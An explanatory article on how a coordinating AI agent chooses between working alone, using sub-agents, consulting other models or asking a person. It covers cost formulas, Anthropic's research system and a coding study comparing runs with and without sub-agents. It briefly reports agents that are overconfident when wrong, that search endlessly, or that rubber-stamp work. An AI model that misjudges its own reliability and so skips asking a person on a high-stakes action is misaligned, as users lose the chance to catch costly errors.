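# When an AI agent should do the work itself, use sub-agents, consult other models or ask a person

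## The choices open to a coordinating agent and how to compare them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, gives it tools such as web search, a file store or an email account. The model calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step until it judges the task done. On a long task, the agent must repeatedly decide whether to do the next piece of work itself, hand it to other agents, consult another model, or stop and ask a person.

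Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find and book a restaurant for her mother's eightieth birthday, on a Saturday in June, for thirty guests, including one in a wheelchair and two with nut allergies. The agent searches, opens restaurant pages, reads menus and notes prices. All of this accumulates in its context window, the text that a model can read at one time. Developers measure that text in tokens, and providers bill for model use by the token. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies by model. According to *Claude Context Window Size (2026)* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Morph of documentation from the AI company Anthropic, one million tokens hold about 750,000 words on Anthropic's older Claude models and about 555,000 on Claude 4.7 and later, which split the same text into more tokens.

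The coordinating agent is the one that holds Ruth's whole request. It can start a sub-agent, a separate instance of a model with its own context window, and give it one part of the job, such as every restaurant in the old town. The sub-agent starts from a brief (its instructions and background), does the work and sends back a report. A handoff is any transfer of work or results between agents.

Suppose three restaurants remain and the agent can't easily choose between them. It can use a council, which means putting the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and combining the answers. It can also ask a single stronger model, called an advisor model, whether the cancellation terms cover illness. Before it pays a non-refundable deposit, it can stop and ask Ruth. Passing a decision to a stronger model or a person instead of making it is called escalation.

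### Why a long task strains one agent

A language model keeps nothing between steps, so the harness resends the whole history each time. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes the input to each turn as all the previous conversation plus the new message. The input therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, but the total number of tokens processed grows much faster. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after fifty steps, and the model has processed 2.55 million tokens in total. After a hundred steps, the history has doubled and the total has roughly quadrupled to 10.1 million. Many providers charge less for text that a model has just processed, which lowers the bill, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps.

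Accuracy can suffer too. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model. Unblocked, a software vendor quoting benchmark results second-hand, gives scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test in which a model must recall the right item among eight similar ones in a text of a million tokens. Any accuracy gained by splitting up a task therefore depends on the model and may shrink, while the rereading happens with every model.

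In theory, sub-agents relieve both problems. Five sub-agents taking ten steps each read 550,000 tokens in total, compared with 2.55 million for the single agent, not counting what the coordinating agent reads. Each sub-agent could take about twenty-two steps before the five together had read as much as the single agent. But if each runs its own fifty-step search, they read five times as much as the single agent, and nothing in the arrangement itself prevents that.

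### What each choice adds to the bill

When an agent does the work itself, it uses tokens and fills its context window. Delegating the work adds several kinds of overhead that are easy to overlook.

A sub-agent sees none of the coordinating agent's history, so it depends on the brief it is given. In *SearchSwarm*, a system for long research on the web, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the sub-agent work from the brief alone and return a report without the steps that led to it. They report that when a brief holds only a bare instruction, sub-agents tend to search aimlessly or investigate again what the coordinating agent has already confirmed. They therefore require each brief to explain why the subtask matters, what is already established, what remains uncertain and which directions have failed. For the birthday lunch, the brief should include the wheelchair, the allergies, the budget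 and the two places Ruth has already rejected, with her reasons. Writing such a brief takes work, since the coordinating agent has to foresee what the sub-agent will need.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued that software agents which cooperate need a principled theory of delegation, one that covers how closely the task is specified, whether the delegate may delegate further, and who keeps control. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), they define delegation as a case where an agent "needs or likes an action of another agent" and includes it in its own plan. Delegation is closed when the brief specifies the action completely ("ring these five restaurants and ask whether the entrance has steps"). It is open when the brief names a result and leaves the method to the delegate ("find somewhere her mother would enjoy"). Open delegation is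 often unavoidable, because the delegator lacks the local and up-to-date knowledge that the method depends on. But the more the delegate decides for itself, the likelier it is to return something the delegator did not expect.

Sub-agents also duplicate context. Five sub-agents need five copies of the background, and all five may open the same restaurant guide. A less obvious drawback is waiting. Sub-agents run one after another unless a developer makes them run in parallel, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that such a system uses the tokens of several agents without the gain in speed. Parallel sub-agents may finish at very different times, and a coordinating agent that needs all the reports has to wait for the slowest.

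Information goes missing when the coordinating agent merges the reports. Suppose the sub-agent searching the old town learns that a marathon will close the city centre on that Saturday. The sub-agent searching along the river needs to know this, but will find out only if the coordinating agent sees the connection and passes the news on. Anthropic calls the coordinating agent an information bottleneck for this reason, and adds that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

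The coordinating agent also has to decide who, if anyone, checks the work it delegates. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the delegate checks its own work, a third agent checks it, the delegator checks it, or nobody does. It is easy to leave work unchecked by accident. Since the coordinating agent cannot see how a sub-agent reached its conclusions, Lan and colleagues require every important claim in a report to link to its source, so that the coordinating agent can check it. A separate checking agent needs explicit criteria. If it is told only to see whether the output is good, it will, in Anthropic's words, "rubber-stamp" it. Checking uses tokens or time, so it is worthwhile only where errors are common enough or serious enough.

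Every member of a council answers the whole question, so the cost of answering rises with the number of members, and something then has to combine the answers. An advisor model costs more per token and needs its own brief. Asking a person adds almost no tokens, but it can still be the most burdensome choice because it takes Ruth's attention and the work may stop until she replies.

These overheads set a minimum size for work worth handing over, as computer scientists knew long before language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) described how a network of processors could share out work by negotiation, and simulated one that mapped vehicle traffic from scattered sensors. A processor with a task to place, the manager, broadcast an announcement. Idle processors that met the requirements sent in bids, and the manager awarded the contract to the most suitable. A contractor could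 split its task again and become a manager in turn. Smith observed that the idea of a contract suggests relatively large tasks. With small tasks, the effort of distributing work can outweigh the speed gained. He thought the protocol best suited to problems that break into relatively independent subtasks. Lan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Their coordinating agent gathers information itself when a subtask is so shallow that the overhead of delegating it would outweigh the context saved.

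Bidding has mostly disappeared, though. Smith's processors had different sensors in different places, so the manager could learn something from their bids. A sub-agent is often a copy of the model that starts it, so it has nothing useful to put in a bid. The coordinating agent must estimate for itself what a sub-agent will be able to do.

### Four reasons for starting a sub-agent

Developers give several reasons for using sub-agents and tend not to distinguish between them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, lists five benefits: sub-agents preserve context, enforce limits on tools, let users reuse configurations, specialise behaviour and control costs by sending work to cheaper models. The list omits speed, which may be the first benefit that comes to mind. It helps to consider four reasons separately, because each can apply without the others and each has its own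 simpler alternative to sub-agents.

Several sub-agents working at once can finish sooner than one agent working through a list, if no part has to wait for another's results and the harness actually runs the sub-agents at the same time. Working in parallel does not reduce the number of tokens used or directly improve the quality of the answer.

**Isolation.** Context isolation means keeping one part of the work out of the context window used for another. The old-town sub-agent reads forty menus and gives the coordinating agent one paragraph about them. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares sub-agents to browser tabs, where you can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. Isolation works just as well when sub-agents run one at a time, and it needs no second model. Lan and colleagues classify their own system as context management within a single agent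 because every sub-agent is the same model starting afresh. The brief and the report then serve as a summary written by the model, replacing a fixed rule for cutting old text.

**Specialisation.** A sub-agent can have its own instructions and tools. One might have instructions on food allergens, while another can read Ruth's calendar but not her bank account. Limiting tools is a safeguard, and a separate agent is a natural place to apply the limit. Expertise is a weaker reason to use a sub-agent, because the coordinating agent can often avoid the handoff by loading the same instructions itself as a skill (a set of instructions that an agent opens only when a task calls for it).

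The coordinating agent can use **a different model**, such as a cheaper one for routine reading or a stronger one for difficult reasoning. The gain comes from the difference between the models, so a copy of the same model doesn't provide it, whatever role its instructions give it.

It helps to ask which of the four purposes a proposed sub-agent would serve. If the purpose is speed but the parts of the task depend on each other, or if it is expertise that a page of instructions would supply, the agent may as well do the work itself.

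### Putting the choices on one scale

Decision theory can be used to weigh these gains against their drawbacks, and Horvitz applied it to a much smaller decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). When a user opened a message in Microsoft's email software, his program, LookOut, estimated from the text the probability that the user would want to schedule something, then chose whether to open the calendar, ask first or do nothing. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected value of acting is *p* times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − *p*) times the value of an unwanted one. The expected value of doing nothing is calculated the same way. The program should act when *p* is above the threshold at which the two are equal.

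His third option was to ask the user. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want the action, asking first is usually worse than simply doing it. Asking is therefore best when the program is only moderately sure what the user wants, and the single threshold becomes two, one for asking and a higher one for acting. The thresholds also vary with the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program should then be surer before it acts.

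The same reasoning extends to an agent that has several ways of getting a job done. The value of each way is

value = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*

where *p* is the chance that the result the agent finally accepts is right, *V* is what a right result is worth, *L* is the loss from an error that nobody detects, and *C* is the full cost: tokens, the brief, duplicated reading, waiting, merging, checking, redoing rejected work, and people's time. Horvitz's *p* concerned what the user wanted. Here *p* covers that and the quality of the work too, since a flawless booking at the wrong kind of restaurant is still a failure.

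The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. A good booking is worth 100 to Ruth. If a problem comes to light only on the day, such as a flight of steps at the door, she loses 200. In the last column the guests are flying in from abroad, and she loses 1,000 for the same problem.

| Choice | *p* | *C* | Value if *L* = 200 | Value if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works alone | 0.80 | 5 | 35 | −125 |
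| Sub-agents | 0.86 | 19 | 39 | −73 |
| Council | 0.84 | 20 | 32 | −96 |
| A person | 0.97 | 60 | 31 | 7 |

For the sub-agents in the first case the sum is 86 − 28 − 19 = 39, the best of the four, though only just. With the larger loss, the person comes out ahead by a wide margin. The agents' reliability and the prices are the same in both cases, but being right is worth more in the second. One percentage point of *p* is worth (*V* + *L*)/100, which is 3 in the first case and 11 in the second. A person is 11 points more reliable than the sub-agents here and costs 41 more. That extra reliability is worth 33 in the first case, which is less than the extra cost, and 121 in the second, which is more.

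With these numbers, the agent should work alone while *L* is below about 133, use sub-agents from there to about 273, and ask the person above that. The council is never the best choice because it costs more and is less reliable than the sub-agents, but this result follows from the invented inputs and is not evidence about councils in general. Three of the four values in the last column are negative, so if leaving the booking undone causes no loss, doing nothing is better than those three options.

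An agent can sometimes change *L* instead of changing who does the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists reversibility among the task properties that should govern how an agent delegates. A sent email or a financial trade, for example, is harder to undo than a draft email. If the restaurant will hold the table without a deposit until somebody has visited, a mistake costs little and the agents are worth using again.

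### The hard quantity

Ruth can roughly estimate *V* and *L*, and a harness can count tokens and minutes. The chance of being right, *p*, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. In the first case above, the sub-agents lead the lone agent by 4. If their true *p* is 0.84 instead of 0.86, their value drops to 33 and the lead is gone.

Few developers could measure *p* that precisely. If a developer runs a hundred similar tasks each way and gets 80 right with a single agent and 86 with sub-agents, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. It would take about three hundred tasks each way for a six-point gap to be two standard errors above zero. The developer's record is also biased, because the undetected errors that cause the loss *L* are recorded as successes.

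Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem either. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are factually wrong, and that correcting this usually takes custom technical work. They also distinguish an agent's options by how much it knows about the delegate: it can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, use an outside agent that has earned its trust, or try one it has never worked with. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence, and an untried agent's expected cost may look low only because nobody has yet seen it fail.

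In the invented example, not knowing *p* does little harm when the stakes are low. When *L* is 200, the values of the four choices are within 8 of each other, so a wrong choice loses little. When *L* is 1,000, asking a person beats the next best choice by 80, so an error of a few points in any estimate would not change the decision. Overconfidence can do much more harm at high stakes. An agent that believes its *p* is 0.97 when it is really 0.80 will calculate a value of 62 for working alone, prefer that to the 7 for asking a person, and choose an option whose true value is −125.

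## Anthropic's research system and parallel search

Web research is a natural place to try sub-agents because an agent reads a lot and keeps little of it. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) announced the Research feature, which searches the web and a user's Google Workspace files and returns an answer in minutes. Two months later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described how the feature divides its work.

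### How the system works

In one test, Anthropic had the system identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Most of the work is the same lookup, repeated for several dozen companies.

The coordinating agent, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first makes a plan and saves it to memory outside its context window, so that the plan isn't lost when the harness truncates the context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then writes briefs for sub-agents and starts them, usually three to five at once. Each sub-agent runs its own searches in its own context window, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and finally returns condensed findings.

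The coordinating agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it starts more sub-agents or changes the plan. When they are enough, the harness passes them to a separate citation agent, which searches the documents for passages that support each claim. This links the report's claims to their sources, but it happens after the research has ended, so it won't find a board member whom the sub-agents missed.

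The programmer Willison (2025) quotes part of the published prompt in *Anthropic*, a post on his blog. The prompt instructs the coordinating agent to do any quick initial investigation itself, to start sub-agents together (typically three) unless the question is straightforward, and to leave "any extensive tool calls" to them.

### The results and the extra tokens

Anthropic reports that a system in which Claude Opus 4 coordinated sub-agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal evaluation. On a question about board members, the multi-agent system found the right answers by dividing the work, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

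The 90.2% is a relative improvement, and Anthropic gives neither of the scores behind it. If the evaluation had a maximum score, the single agent can't have scored more than about 53% of it, because a 90.2% improvement on anything higher would exceed the maximum. So the single agent must have done badly on these questions. Anthropic also doesn't state how many questions there were or how many tokens each system used, and it was testing its own product.

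It does report that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. The multi-agent system is therefore nearly four times as expensive as the single agent, close to the ratio between the invented costs of 19 and 5 in Ruth's case. These are typical figures, and people may bring harder questions to the larger system, so the ratio on any one question could be quite different.

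Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem."

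This makes the headline result hard to interpret. The multi-agent system probably also used several times as much compute, so the gain might come from dividing the work or from doing more of it. Only a comparison that gives one agent and several agents the same total compute can separate the two. The distinction may not have mattered much to a user in 2025, because a single agent started losing its earlier context at 200,000 tokens and so couldn't easily put four times the tokens to good use. Willison, who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, thought that getting around this limit was their key benefit. If he is right, the benefit should shrink as context windows grow.

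More tokens don't guarantee a better answer. An agent may run for a long time because it is making progress or because it is stuck. Some of Anthropic's early agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running the sub-agents in parallel and having each one use three or more tools at once.

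### How many sub-agents, and what to tell them

Early versions of the system started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and the agents distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic found that agents are bad at judging how much effort a question deserves, so it wrote rules into the coordinating agent's prompt:

| Type of question | Sub-agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | None (one agent does the work) | 3 to 10 |
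| Comparing things directly | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10, with clearly divided responsibilities | No fixed number |

With these rules, the coordinating agent only has to recognise what kind of question it has, which it can mostly do from the wording. It doesn't have to estimate its chance of being right with and without help. However, the thresholds are rules of thumb. Anthropic reports that they stopped the agent from putting too much effort into simple questions, but doesn't explain how it chose the numbers. Some developers instead train the model to decide when to delegate.

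At first the coordinating agent wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The sub-agents couldn't see each other's work, so only the brief could prevent overlap. Anthropic decided that every brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. For the question about board members, the coordinating agent might name ten companies, ask for a table of directors with the page where each name appears, recommend the companies' own websites, and explain that other sub-agents are handling the rest.

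A good brief does not correct a bias that all the sub-agents share. Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose search-optimised content farms over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. Starting more sub-agents would have produced more reports with the same bias. Anthropic fixed the bias by adding advice about source quality to the prompts.

To check changes like this one, Anthropic began with only about 20 test questions. It argues that this is enough early in development, when a change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. A 50-point jump is clear with so few questions, but a six-point gap, like the one in Ruth's case, would be too small to detect.

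### Assigning the search or letting agents choose

In the Research system, the coordinating agent decides where each sub-agent looks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which agents made that decision together while searching for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and compared this with the standard method of pointing separate agents at separate parts of the code. The 45 agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and valid.

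With the model Claude Mythos Preview, agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million. The forum agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but most of that advantage seems to come from their freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

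The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Those 12 are more than half of the flaws the independent agents found, but less than a twentieth of those the forum group found. Still, the independent agents caught nine flaws that the forum group missed, even though the forum group used four times as many tokens.

The best arrangement depends on the purpose of the search. If the aim is to find as many flaws as possible, agents should be free to search wherever flaws are easiest to find. But if someone needs to know that a particular directory is safe, an agent has to search it even if it seems unlikely to contain any. The question about board members is of the second kind, since the answer has to cover every company, including those that are hard to research.

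The experiment can't show how much the forum itself contributed, because the forum group differed from the independent agents in its communication, freedom to choose, reviews and much longer run. Anthropic reports that the forum agents built their own tools and began to specialise, and predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. The model also matters a great deal, since a forum group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

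Letting agents choose is riskier when they are all copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same choice. In an early version of another experiment, Anthropic had 30 agents work together on a game, and 18 independently gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, even though they could talk to each other. So agents with a forum don't always use it to divide up the work.

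### Why search suits delegation

Search tasks often split into independent parts. For example, a sub-agent can look up one company's directors without knowing what other sub-agents have found about other companies. Reading a page also doesn't change it, so two sub-agents that open the same page waste tokens but can't undo each other's work, whereas two agents editing the same file can. In 2025 Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and said that most coding offered fewer opportunities for parallel work than research.

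A sub-agent can also read hundreds of thousands of tokens and return a report of only a few hundred, so the handoff adds little to the total cost. When the output is long, such as a dataset or a block of code, Anthropic suggests that the sub-agent save it to a shared store and send back only a reference. The coordinating agent then doesn't have to copy the output, and no detail is lost in passing it on.

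A miss by one sub-agent usually does limited harm. In the search for flaws, for example, an agent that overlooks one doesn't undermine the other agents' work. A miss matters more when the question requires full coverage, since one missing director makes the answer wrong. But if the coordinating agent has a list of the companies, it can see which one has no answer and send another sub-agent.

These advantages disappear when the answer depends on combining facts that different agents hold. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire, and divided the evidence so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After discussion and a vote, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the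 facts was right nearly every time. These agents were equals taking a vote, so the figures don't apply directly to sub-agents that report to a coordinating agent, but the difficulty is similar. The sub-agent that learns about the marathon on Ruth's Saturday may leave it out of its report because nothing in its part of the search shows that the marathon matters.

### What has changed since June 2025

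The 2025 coordinating agent waited for each set of sub-agents to finish before doing anything else, so it couldn't redirect one that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a newer arrangement, in which the coordinating agent keeps working while its sub-agents run in the background. It can message them, check whether they are still working and give new instructions to those that have finished. The sub-agents can also message each other. Anthropic built this harness for testing, so the Research feature may work differently.

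In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult internal search questions, using a coordinating agent that had no search tools and had to delegate everything. The Opus 5 tests used BrowseComp and included a team of ten agents who could all see the whole question. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic more recently paired a strong coordinating model, Claude Fable 5, with cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 sub-agents on BrowseComp. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post by a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, gives the underlying scores.

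| Models | One agent | Several agents | Cost of several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 throughout | 74.8% | 92.3% | Not stated |
| Opus 4.5 with Haiku 4.5 sub-agents | 74.8% | 87.0% | Not stated |
| Opus 5, team of ten | 90.5% | 93.6% | Higher |
| Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 sub-agents | 90.8% | 86.8% | 46% of one agent's |

The tests differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the gain in accuracy is much smaller where the single agent is already strong. The single Opus 5 agent could use up to ten million tokens on a question, compressing its context as it went, which left the team little room to improve on it. The team's main advantage was speed. By Anthropic's estimate, five agents finished 5.6 times as fast as the single agent and ten agents 5.9 times as fast, so the second five agents added almost no speed.

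The quality of the coordinating agent matters a lot. In the 2025 test, Sonnet 4.5 sub-agents scored 85.4% when Opus 4.5 directed them and 66.5% when another Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing the sub-agents under Opus 4.5 made a much smaller difference.

Delegating to sub-agents that run on a cheaper model can cost less than using a single agent. In *Coordinator pattern*, one of Anthropic's worked examples for developers, Abrams (2026) asked for the entrance fee and reservation rules of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States. A single Fable 5 agent cost about 2.5 times as much as a Fable 5 coordinating agent with Sonnet 5 sub-agents, and took about three times as long. Both read about the same amount, but the team did most of its reading at the cheaper model's price. Abrams had instructed the single agent to verify every fact from two sources. Without that instruction, it read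 one source per fact and cost less than the team, so the team saves money only when the user wants that level of checking.

The saving also depends on how much there is to read. Claude Fast relays experiments by Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, on an easier set of BrowseComp questions that needed about 0.37 million tokens of reading each, compared with 31 million in the full set. On the easier questions, using Fable 5 to direct Sonnet 5 cost 60% more than using Fable 5 alone and brought no improvement. These are one engineer's results, reported second-hand, but a simple calculation shows why a sub-agent must read a minimum amount before it saves money. Suppose the brief and the report are 2,000 tokens each. At the standard prices that Claude Fast quotes, writing and reading the two documents costs about 16 cents. Sonnet 5 saves seven dollars on every million tokens it reads in place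 of Fable 5, so it has to read about 22,000 tokens to recover that cost. The real minimum is higher, since each sub-agent also has a fixed setup cost, and Abrams found that splitting the same work into more and narrower briefs raised the bill. In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that using fewer sub-agents can improve quality as well as reduce cost.

Abrams also found a mistake that neither the team nor the single agent caught. Both verified all twenty facts against the National Park Service's website, but both had taken the list of parks from the model's memory. The list put Kings Canyon in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains. Abrams recommends delegating one more task to check the premise when it matters.

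## Coding agents run with and without sub-agents

Coding is harder to divide among agents than web research. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), a day before Anthropic described its multi-agent research system. Yan argued that coding agents working in parallel make choices that clash, and that one agent should hold the whole context.

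### Cognition's case for a single writer

In Yan's example, a user wants a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The coordinating agent assigns the moving background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. The coordinating agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

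Yan thought a fuller brief wouldn't solve this. By the time a real agent divides up a task, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and used tools to explore the problem, and any detail of that history could change how a sub-agent should read its instructions. He therefore recommended sharing the full record of what each agent has done. But two sub-agents working at the same time still can't see each other's work and, as Yan put it, "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." The bird and the background may therefore end up in different visual styles even if both sub-agents understand the request perfectly.

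He concluded that developers should by default use one agent that works through the task in sequence. If its context window fills up, another model can compress the history into key details and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right. He accepted sub-agents that only answer questions. Claude Code's sub-agents worked that way at the time and never ran alongside the main agent. He and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about search than about writing code.

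Yan offered no measurements, so we can't tell from his post how often parallel agents clash or whether the clashes outweigh the benefits. Ten months later, he changed part of his advice. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition now puts several agents on one task, usually with one agent doing all the writing while the others contribute advice or criticism. For example, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code) that Devin writes, and Yan classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. He gives no false alarm rate, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to copy the arrangement.

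The reviewer works best when it sees none of the coding agent's history, which is the opposite of what Yan recommended for writers. He explains that after hours of work the coding agent's context is full of material the reviewer doesn't need, and that a reviewer that hasn't read the user's instructions is freer to question them.

Cognition has also begun to let several agents write. A managing Devin can split a large job among child Devins and combine their results. Yan reports that the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, that agents acted as if their children had the same information they did, and that children didn't pass on findings their siblings needed. He still considers groups of agents that negotiate without a manager "mostly a distraction."

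### 354 tasks, each with and without sub-agents

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with and without access to sub-agents. It tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K3. Each product attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents enabled and once with them disabled, using the same model, prompt, environment and time limit. When sub-agents were enabled, the main agent decided whether to start any, when, and how many. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at standard prices.

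The tasks came from five benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix one reported problem in existing code, often by changing a few dozen lines. In RepoZero, it translates existing code from Python to JavaScript or from C to Rust. In NL2Repo, it writes a whole software library from a written description, and in ProgramBench, it recreates a command-line program that it can run but whose code it can't see. LoopsBench contains the largest projects, whose parts depend on each other. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each product solved completely, first without sub-agents and then with them.

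| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

Claude Code solved 164 of the 354 tasks without sub-agents and 122 with them. With sub-agents, Kimi Code's total fell from 155 to 136, and Codex's rose from 146 to 154. Li and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks a product solved in one run but not the other and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. After a correction for testing three products, the declines were significant for Claude Code (*p* ≈ 0.0000005) and Kimi Code (*p* ≈ 0.013), but the improvement for Codex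 was not (*p* ≈ 0.23). These totals depend on the mix of tasks, and 250 of the 354 came from SWE-bench Verified and RepoZero, the two benchmarks with the least code to write.

Claude Code's score on LoopsBench tripled because it solved six tasks with sub-agents, including the two it solved without them. The same test on the four additional tasks gives *p* = 0.125, so chance could explain the gain. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which built the benchmark from coursework, the histories of open-source projects and chains of research papers, offers some independent support for the gain. It compared four ways of keeping an agent working on a long project. Claude Code's workflows, which hand pieces to sub-agents, solved the most tasks, at 24%, compared with 18% when Claude Code kept working toward a stated goal. Those percentages can't all come from the full set of 112 tasks, so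 this comparison is loose too.

Li and colleagues also measured partial progress as the share of tests passed. Averaged over the three products, sub-agents lowered this share by 8.3 points on RepoZero, left it unchanged on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. The average size of the reference solutions increases in the same order, so Li and colleagues associate larger projects with larger gains. Only Codex's differences rose steadily in that order, from −0.3 to 2.6, 4.8 and 6.0 points. Claude Code lost 23.4 points on RepoZero, which accounts for nearly all of the average loss there, and Kimi Code lost 6.6 on NL2Repo.

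Claude Code used 1.41 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them, and Codex used 3.31 times as many, with Kimi Code in between. Codex used 24 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.7 million without them. Mean runtime was also longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster in 102, and at least 20% faster in only 46.

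On SWE-bench Verified, sub-agents made Claude Code less likely to succeed and raised the cost, so delegating was the worse choice however much a solution was worth. On LoopsBench, Claude Code solved three times as many tasks with sub-agents while using 1.4 times the tokens, which reduced its tokens per solved task from about 217 million to 101 million. Codex solved one more LoopsBench task with sub-agents but used about 1.1 billion more tokens.

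### How the three products delegate

Codex starts sub-agents one at a time. Each call returns immediately, so the main agent can continue its own work and handle results as they arrive. Claude Code's main agent writes a script that specifies which sub-agents to start, in what order, and which must wait for others. Kimi Code's main agent fills in a template for a batch of sub-agents, launches them together and waits for the batch to finish.

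| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the run when the first sub-agent starts (median) | 4% | 22% | 26% |
| Sub-agents started per hard LoopsBench task (mean) | About 4 | 134 | 67 |
| Most running at once on those tasks (mean) | About 2 | 25 | 37 |
| Share of the run with at least two running (median, all tasks) | 24% | 53% | 16% |

Codex delegates early because it needs only one assignment to start a sub-agent, whereas the others plan a whole script or batch first. In about a quarter of its runs, Codex started sub-agents that never ran at the same time, so any benefit in those runs didn't come from sub-agents working in parallel with each other. Claude Code often adds agents at the end to review what earlier ones did, and its last sub-agent typically finished when the run did, which left the main agent little time to combine the results.

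All three tended to start more sub-agents on harder tasks, with an average of 6.7 on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. Most of that increase came from LoopsBench. Some tasks are hard because one central component takes a lot of work, and extra sub-agents then have nothing independent to do.

### What went wrong

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled, each next to the same product's run without them. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.77). They found coordination faults in 650 runs and 804 faults in total, which they sorted into 28 patterns in four groups:

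| Group | Faults | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | Overwriting a file that is part of the final product (120) |
| Managing sub-agents after they start | 233 | Stopping sub-agents before they finish (128) |
| Dividing up the work | 229 | Launching more work than the time allows (154) |
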